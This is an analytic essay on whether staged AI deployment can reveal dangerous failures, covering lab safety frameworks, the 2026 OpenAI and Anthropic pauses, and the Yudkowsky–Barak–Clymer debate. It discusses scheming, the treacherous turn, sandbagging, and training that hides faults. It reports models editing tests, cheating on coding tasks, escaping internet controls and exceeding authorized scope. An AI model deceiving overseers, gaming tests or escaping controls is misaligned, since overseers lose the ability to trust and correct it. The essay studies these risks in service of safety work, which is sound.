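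Revision can also weaken a policy. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of progress unless someone also checks whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

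Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic. The 2025 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* presents him as believing that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He still supports company-led experiments, and thinks a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt and try out policies that regulators could later require.

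### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, publicly objected to the company's March 2025 account of its own history. TechCrunch reported his posts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He praised most of the document but rejected its contrast between the caution of 2019 and today's iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the release was "100% consistent" with the current philosophy, and that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

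He also objected to judging the decision by its outcome. He conceded that releasing the whole model at once would probably have been fine, but OpenAI did not know that at the time. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the document treated concerns as alarmist and would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

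Nolan reported that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and no public reply to Brundage has surfaced. But the company seems to have changed the disputed passage within days. Mowshowitz quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate," the word Brundage attacked, and says OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current page calls the caution "outsized" and says OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model. Adding "initially" makes the passage more accurate, but the company still presents its caution as excessive.

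Brundage has the better case on the history. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, also describes OpenAI releasing more capable versions in stages. Mowshowitz goes a little too far in defending the release as a test that could still be switched off, since OpenAI could not recall a version that people had downloaded. Even so, OpenAI was learning from each step before taking the next, which is what it now recommends.

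It is harder to say whether OpenAI used the right amount of caution. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, looks back on the decision. Clark compares forecasting harm to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong. This makes it difficult to justify a restriction now by pointing to harms that may arrive much later. By 2024, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. The delay hindered researchers who wanted the model, and the harm OpenAI feared did not visibly follow the full release, but neither fact shows that OpenAI should have known this in advance.

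The episode also provides little evidence about perverse behavior. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it feared that malicious people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, and was not comparably worried that the model would pursue a flawed goal.

Brundage's point about the burden of proof applies to both dangers. If critics must prove that a model is dangerous before its developer holds it back, they may need evidence that only deployment can supply. A developer that must prove a model safe before releasing it has the same problem. A small, reversible release can provide the evidence in either case while keeping any harm tolerable. But if a release could do irreversible harm, proof of danger may come only after the harm has happened.

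## The case that small steps cannot cover the most dangerous one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that AI developers are heading towards a release of that kind. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to cause an irrecoverable failure, after which people can no longer correct the system or undo the damage. The methods then have to work on a system strong enough to cause one. The book is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and the failure they have in mind is that it kills everyone.

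### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two situations Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that whatever makes a system safe Before must still make it safe After, when nobody would survive a failed test to learn from it. The situation would also count as After if several AI systems could overpower people by acting together, even if none of them could do it alone.

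A system's options change with its strength. Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator and tries him out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can watch him, beat him up or deny him the job. He also never faces the most important choice, whether to send the army to intimidate parliament.

Developers could try to simulate the choice to seize power by convincing a weak AI that it can, then watching what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system dumb enough to be fooled, and that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers could also study a model's internal workings and predict how it would act with real power. A good enough theory of AI cognition might allow this, but the first real test of the theory would come only once an AI could actually seize power.

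Even an excellent theory can fail that test. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Physicists who know only Newton's laws ask for permission to launch. Those laws have an enormous record of correct predictions, and the only evidence against them is a few oddities, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, so a regulator would have had to refuse permission on the basis of that small discrepancy.

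Yudkowsky and Soares dispute two of the safeguard's five conditions. They deny that failures will always be bearable, and they doubt that lessons from earlier steps will hold at the step where failures stop being bearable. Their argument is compatible with the other three conditions: power might grow in small steps, people might observe each step well, and developers might correct every failure they find. It applies only to systems that could defeat the people overseeing them, so it is not an objection to letting a complaints assistant draft replies before it can close tickets.

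### Irretrievable failures

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay that compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with space probes and war. NASA landed its Viking 1 probe on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it there, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. The probe worked for six years. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could receive no further updates, including one to fix the mistake.

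A company can undo most faults in a hosted AI model by rolling it back, much as engineers could correct most faults on Viking 1 by radio. But rollback can't undo a fault that disables rollback itself or puts a copy of the model beyond the company's reach.

Another probe, Mars Observer, failed despite careful testing. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel vapors had leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics. Yudkowsky grants that the mission would have failed much earlier without these advantages, but they weren't enough. He thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space.

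Experience can also mislead. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have won the battles of that war. Its generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion crossed the border after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its forts before the next arrived.

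When Yudkowsky says that humanity gets "one shot" at superintelligence, he means the whole undertaking. A new shoe company can try many designs, but it usually gets only one chance to avoid running out of money. A developer can likewise survive hundreds of small AI failures without learning whether it would survive a large one. He adds that lending a man ten dollars can't show whether he is safe to trust with a billion, because the man can tell which sum is worth stealing.

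These cases show that careful people can learn a great deal and still fail. They don't show how often that happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for having failed. AI is harder in one respect, because a model can detect a test and behave differently, which a valve can't do. But AI developers can examine a long series of working models before they build a superintelligence, whereas NASA could not bring Mars Observer back halfway to inspect it.

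Soares had already raised the issue with Sam Altman, who sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. The draft said that OpenAI had to deploy weaker systems to avoid a situation where it had only one shot to get it right. Soares replied that continuously deploying weak systems would not help with the one-shot problems he expected. He thought the argument sounded like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He also pointed out that developers can learn from the systems they already have by studying how they work inside.

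In the published version, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize." Whether or not Soares prompted the change, the new wording allows for some one-shot situations. Soares wrote afterwards that Altman had cut some text and occasionally rephrased sentences to fit more points of view, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to shift his own views on the important disagreements. Soares's comments on this point were brief, though, and in one he said he was noting a disagreement without trying to argue it.

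### Whether smooth progress helps

The fullest reply from someone at a leading developer is *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI. He thinks the book is wrong to draw a sharp line between Before and After. He argues that AI has improved continuously so far, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He also expects people to use AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it, so society will grow stronger as the systems do. He complains that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but never mentions the successful reactors and space missions.

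A commenter under the post, whom other participants treat as Yudkowsky, replied, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Even if each step is small, gradual deployment is a safeguard only if developers can learn from the earlier steps how the AI will behave at the most dangerous one.

Barak thinks gradual deployment does cover the most dangerous step, and he rewrote the story of Bob to explain why. In his version, developers build many generations of Bobs. The early ones work as interns and the later ones as managers, and then perhaps one becomes the real mayor of a town and another runs a province. For the last Bob to surprise everyone, all the earlier ones must have hidden their intentions perfectly when they couldn't do anything else perfectly. Barak considers this logically possible but highly unlikely. He expects increasingly large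 failures long before one that kills everyone.

He does not think AI will be safe by default. People might explain the failures away and end up in a very bad place. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all."

The main difficulty for Barak's reply is that a system may behave well because it is weak or because someone is watching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem the treacherous turn. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals has a reason to cooperate only while rebellion would fail, since the developers would retrain it or shut it down. More months of good behavior do little to distinguish such a system from a trustworthy one, because both would behave well.

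One commenter described how this could happen even if progress were perfectly smooth. Suppose a model's chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the model knows its chance and will act only when it reaches 23%. The company sees 22 days of good behavior. A cautious company might trick the model into overestimating its chance by five points. The model would then act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and the company would probably stop it and learn something. But the company doesn't know the model's threshold, and if the model is waiting for 99%, the same trick exposes it only when its real chance is 94%.

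Barak objected that the example involves one model that cares only about taking over. In practice there would be many copies, from several companies, and some would probably get caught even if all of them calculated correctly. A model with more ordinary hidden aims would also act on them earlier. He found it implausible that a model would want only to take over the world, identify with its successors, and wait several generations until one of them was strong enough to act. He cited research he had worked on that found some tendency towards covert behavior in existing models.

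Those are good reasons to expect some warnings, but the warnings may not apply to the most dangerous models. Another commenter agreed that researchers could probably study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He then supposed that models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their scheming, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study scheming only in models that hide it poorly, and what they learned might not apply to more capable ones. Barak conceded that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expected useful results.

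Barak accepts that AI systems throughout the world's infrastructure could cause damage up to the scale of extinction if they suddenly turned malicious together. But he argues that the line between systems that could do this and systems that could not will be crossed gradually, over many models and many years, and that lessons learned before the line will still apply after it. His argument depends mostly on the second claim, because even a gradual crossing ends with systems that could do that much damage.

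Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, appears to have joined the same discussion. He agreed that progress would be fairly continuous. His comment suggests that the discussion would be easier to settle if we knew whether AI systems will take over their own company's data center, cause trouble and get caught several times before one could succeed for good. If he expected that, he would think people had several chances to learn, but he expects progress to be too fast. So he and Barak disagree more about how many serious failures people will survive along the way than about whether development is smooth.

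Mowshowitz made a related objection to OpenAI's 2025 argument from continuity. He accepts that AGI will not appear in an instant, but he thinks a gradual rise can still include points at which a precaution stops working or no longer matches the threat. He expects safety methods to fail at about the time failure becomes much more dangerous, because the same new ability can cause both. For example, a model that can plan around its monitor is harder to control and can also do more harm. He thinks developers who wait for visible damage before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

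### Failures nobody can see

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reached a similar worry by another route in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If that works for AI, he reasons, humanity will probably survive, since people can fix the problems they see or at least avoid making them worse. Most of the remaining danger therefore lies in futures where the process breaks down. He describes several ways it could:

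- Abilities increase suddenly, and whichever system makes the jump has to be right the first time.
- A system behaves well to deceive the people watching it.
- Attempts at correction make problems harder to see without removing them.
- Nobody thinks of the right question. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works, and nobody asks whether it would also make a bomb.
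- People cannot check a warning when they get one. If an AI tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode, the lord can find out only by learning a great deal of chemistry or by mixing the powder himself.
- The harm takes too long to appear, as it did with leaded gasoline.
- People need experts but lack the knowledge to tell good experts from bad ones.
- The thing people want is hard to measure, so they improve something else.

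For the last of these, Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But if he wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants, he can't learn from trial and error alone whether he has succeeded. Christiano expected people to manage this problem for a while by improving their measures and adding restrictions, until the system became too complicated for people to keep up with.

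Wentworth says one of the most basic ways the process can fail is that correction hides problems. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers change the software so that it fails without reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time.

He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, does the same thing. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. People consistently overlook certain kinds of mistakes, so training favors those mistakes over ones that people catch. This can happen in a model too weak to plan a deception.

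Suppose testers find 100 faults and the developers train the model until the tests no longer detect any of them. In 80 cases the model has improved, and in the other 20 it has learned a version of the fault that the testers miss. The model is better than it was, but the test results count all 100 cases as successes and contain no information about the faults that remain. The developers also have more reason to trust the model with the next step.

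The nearest unblocked strategy problem gives reason to expect a similar outcome when the system searches for ways around a ban. The complaints assistant, for instance, kept moving to methods that fewer people noticed. With a slower release, the company would have found the closed tickets after less harm, but it might still have missed the form.

A good safety record could mean that developers had removed a fault or that they had taught the model to hide it. One commenter on Barak's post said he would be more optimistic if current models scored almost zero on failures in safety tests, and almost never lied in their written reasoning or deleted a customer's code. That standard is sensible, and current models do not meet it, but a model that had learned to hide its faults could also score near zero. Developers can partly distinguish the two cases by keeping some checks out of training, so that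 training never rewards the model for passing them.

Wentworth considered the objection that large organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replied that it was hard to wipe out the species with the abilities people had in the 20th century. This is true, but it also means there are few historical examples of the outcome he fears.

Researchers can use his argument to decide where to look for danger, but not to estimate how much there is. Someone who expects nearly all serious AI failures to be visible early could accept the argument completely and still favor gradual deployment. Gradual deployment is also still useful for removing the failures people can see, though it would be a mistake to treat their disappearance as evidence about the failures people can't see.

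### Passing trust along a chain

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) that people may never have to make the large leap themselves. He thinks an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the near certainty he attributes to Yudkowsky. He thinks the reasons for concern in Yudkowsky's book are compatible with a takeover probability from 10% to 90%.

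His more modest proposal begins with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert a year. Developers ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year projects. That successor then builds one they can trust with even harder work, including tasks outside AI research. Each system has to align only a slightly stronger one, so no person or machine ever has to align a system vastly smarter than itself.

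A weaker system can check a stronger one if it has some advantage. Clymer suggests using many one-year systems to grade a single two-year system. The graders could also test the stronger system on hard forecasting problems from historical records, where they know what happened and it doesn't.

Clymer responds to the objection that he has only divided one dangerous leap into many small ones. He argues that the work devoted to oversight grows as the overseen systems become more capable, so the gap at each step stays small. He also cites evidence that obedience transfers well. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and in other languages.

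The chain still has to pass from Before to After. Clymer acknowledges that systems near its beginning might already be able to seize power. He thinks they would be unlikely to, because they would be doing research much like their training tasks and would have to disobey instructions to take over. Nobody would have given them an army and told them to do what they thought best. But Yudkowsky and Soares define After by what a system could do if it preferred to, whatever its job. Clymer is therefore claiming that a system that obeyed when betrayal would have failed will also obey on a similar task when betrayal would succeed.

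The book anticipates this plan too. According to Clymer, it argues that an AI able to solve superintelligence alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and would therefore be too dangerous to trust until the problem was already solved. Clymer thinks a large number of competent one-year researchers would be enough, and he doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

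A commenter objected that Clymer had assumed the hardest part, a trustworthy system to start with, and noted that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. A program can often catch this sort of cheating by checking whether the model altered the tests. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI will make its successor more obedient or better at escaping oversight. Clymer replied that people need to align only the earliest system in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. He admitted that such a system might already be scheming.

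The risk also grows with the length of the chain. If each handover has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and the risks are independent, the chance that all of 50 handovers succeed is only about 60%. Clymer could answer that the chance of failure should fall along the way because later systems will be better at alignment. That may be right, but a system that has gone wrong would probably pass on its faults, and the people at the start of the chain would have trouble noticing. Gradual deployment can provide good evidence about the early handovers, but less about the later ones, which machines would mostly supervise.

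### How much has to carry over

According to commenters under *Irretrievability*, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim, but he thinks earlier experiments and failures will teach lessons that are still useful on the critical try.

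In his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier AI systems can teach people something, just as earlier probes taught NASA something, but he expects the lessons to fall short. One commenter compared the dispute to a conversation about whether a household will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be settled by pointing out that selling paintings brings in money.

Another commenter agreed that there would be critical tries, but thought that preparing with weaker systems could substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. How much it helped would depend on how long people had with those systems, how well they used the time, and how closely the weaker systems resembled the stronger ones. Yudkowsky's essay had not changed this commenter's mind, because its historical examples do not measure any of these factors for AI.

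A comment that appears to be Kokotajlo's makes the disagreement easier to handle by treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit is very much a first try, while a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely is hardly one, even with new astronauts aboard. A try is "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. He expects at least one future AI system to be both critical and quite far towards the "first" end, because it would have new training and far more power than any earlier system. It might also be able to tell a test from real use.

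He expects more than one such occasion, since each generation of AI would help to build the next. If people had a two-thirds chance of success each time, and the outcomes were independent, they would get through two occasions only 44% of the time. Two-thirds is his rough guess for a single try with ordinary human optimism and no other difficulties, so the 44% figure is an illustration of how risks accumulate, not a forecast.

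This framing also suggests what could help. Realistic tests on a large scale can make the dangerous step less of a first try, if developers can keep the model from recognizing them. Redundant safeguards and monitoring can make it less critical by keeping a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Both take time, and he thought a company on the verge of building superintelligence, with competitors close behind, would certainly not stop for a year to do this work, though it might stop for a month.

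## The case for slower steps with conditions attached

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, for days or weeks at a time. The leaders of both companies still want to release one model after another and learn from each. But they now argue that taking small steps and watching the results is not enough, and that a developer should have to show it is ready before taking the next step.

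Without such a condition, a developer can see a fault in one model, patch what it can and begin training the next before anyone understands the cause.

The complaints company, for example, might let its assistant edit the form for one product only. It would refuse to extend the permission until someone outside the support team had telephoned 100 customers who opened the form and gave up. The calls would reveal complaints missing from the count of open tickets. But a manager would have to think of requiring the calls in advance, and a condition about false refund promises would not have caught the problem with the form.

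### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids part of this difficulty by basing its conditions on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has seen it misbehave. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before the harm has ever happened. For some dangers, OpenAI therefore does not plan to learn from the first failure, which is a partial concession to critics such as Yudkowsky.

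OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process of making one without human help |
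| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months |

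If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have suitable security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before using it internally at scale. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development."

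All this depends on tests that can detect when a model has reached a threshold. A model might perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

The thresholds are also far too high to catch ordinary perverse behavior. An assistant could steer customers away from a complaint form for years without approaching any threshold. The thresholds are designed for failures too harmful to discover by trial and error, and the company needs other conditions for less serious ones.

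OpenAI seems to have outgrown this version. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming and that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI was still using the old Critical threshold in September, and it appears not to have released a new version by early December.

### How experts ranked staged release

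OpenAI sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how well 27 measures would work if the law required them. They approached 303 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction or discrimination, and 76 replied. The experts rated the measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

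In the survey, staged deployment meant widening API access to a model as monitoring builds confidence in it. Developers would also have to do this before releasing a model's weights. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure on the list, including this one, technically feasible.

However, Uuk and colleagues did not include staged deployment among their eight priority measures. They chose the eight based on how strongly experts agreed that a measure would reduce all four risks and how often experts included it in the ten measures they selected. Safety incident reports, outside audits before deployment and risk assessments before deployment ranked highest. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits would be effective, and almost two-thirds included them in their ten.

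The eight also include a stricter threshold than OpenAI's, set by a regulator or standards body. A company that crossed it would have to halt development and deployment immediately. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would work.

Staged release may still be useful, since an expert could value it and prefer ten other measures. But it has two weaknesses that audits don't share to the same degree. A small trial can't reveal a harm that arises only when millions of people use a model, and an attacker can behave well until the full release. Audits and assessments let people look for such dangers without waiting for users to run into them. Respondents warned, though, that a company's own assessment may be biased towards deployment, and that nobody can predict every risk.

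People from industry made up 17% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so the survey may have missed practical objections. None of the four risks is specifically about a model with a flawed goal. More importantly, Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. That is a sensible way to compare measures, but it leaves out whether a company will keep to a condition that costs it money.

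### What OpenAI paused

In August 2026, OpenAI was dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face and had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

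During the two weeks, staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weak points and extended the monitoring. A company learns more about its security and monitoring from such work than about its model. OpenAI used the delay to the largest run to train and evaluate on a smaller scale first, which was better suited to learning about behavior. The lessons would help only if behavior in the small runs carried over to the large one. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, behavior did not carry over, since only the larger models blocked the on-ramp.

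OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, *Path to Astra* designated Astra the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI began the rollout two days later. OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening its safeguards, and the framework allows a halt to end once adequate safeguards exist. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the evidence and stood to gain from the release. An outsider can't easily tell whether the condition delayed the model or OpenAI fitted the condition to its schedule.

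Later that month, OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet, ITHome reported. OpenAI later said that it had used the pause for safety and security work and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Of the delays in 2026, this one comes closest to what supporters of conditions have in mind, because tests found a relevant kind of misbehavior before customers could encounter it and the company gave up a flagship release.

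OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #196*. Two months may be enough to change how a model is trained and test it again. It is harder to know whether such work removes a tendency or only teaches the model to avoid the tests, which was Wentworth's worry. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. A published safety case for GPT-6.2 would let outsiders see what OpenAI had checked since the failure.

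### Anthropic's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that companies should slow AI development through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey." He thinks stopping it altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He proposes that Congress legislate on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development as a whole.

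Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop later models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He reasons that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Straits Times also reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

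In 14 days, Anthropic's staff could test the model and read records of its work. They might catch a fault that appears in an ordinary day's programming, such as the model editing tests so that its code passes. Catching it early matters because a model that helps build its successor could pass the fault on. But two weeks is too short to catch a fault that emerges only near the end of a long project. With 60 to 90 days, outside evaluators could examine the model, and developers could correct a fault and then watch for similar ones.

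Suppose a company took four months to build each frontier model with help from the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

A waiting period does not guarantee any particular evidence. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows it to use the model on the fifteenth day even if nobody has learned anything. Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that Anthropic's rule does not apply to safety work.

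Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Developers can't learn how a model behaves before building it, so this delay is for preparation. Anthropic used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which gives staff a chance to study a finished model before they rely on it.

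### The objection from competition

Many critics expect a company to drop its conditions once they become expensive, and Anthropic has provided some of their best evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protections around a model to what the model can do. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

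The change is defensible. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may soon reach the same abilities, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. But the pledge now lapses when rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut safety work.

Anthropic had already revised an earlier promise. In 2023, it committed to defining its fourth level of protections, including tests for warning signs, before it trained models that needed the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up document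 on its website but not in its main version history.

Defenders of voluntary conditions can answer that companies have paused anyway. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch for nearly a week of tests, even though competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's account, says he found the delay painful. The six-week delay to pretraining came nine months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, so a company may slow down even when no rule forces it to.

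These pauses had drawbacks, but their limited length and scope kept them small. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, restricting Mythos to vetted organizations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic product manager told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

Some critics accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus in October, so Amodei is less likely to have invented an explanation for the essay. But the company described the delay there as a step to protect the model's weights from theft. That is a good reason to wait, though it is separate from doubt about how the model will behave.

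Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted one of 14 days for Anthropic. The difference may be the clearest sign of competitive pressure, though competition need not be the only reason for it. By his account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, but Amodei says that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance.

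OpenAI draws a similar conclusion. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards that would require a developer to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

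They suggested locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, pointed out that they had not explained how anyone would enforce the standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not fully capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Even a reliable figure would describe general ability, and regulators would still need to know what a model can do with a particular set of permissions.

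A law could remove some of the penalty for waiting, at least among American companies. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a bill, but Stanton wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that the White House might be unreceptive. Some legislators think slower steps would not be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Developers outside the United States could carry on despite such a law, so Amodei also wants coordination with China on safety.

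### Signs that a condition binds

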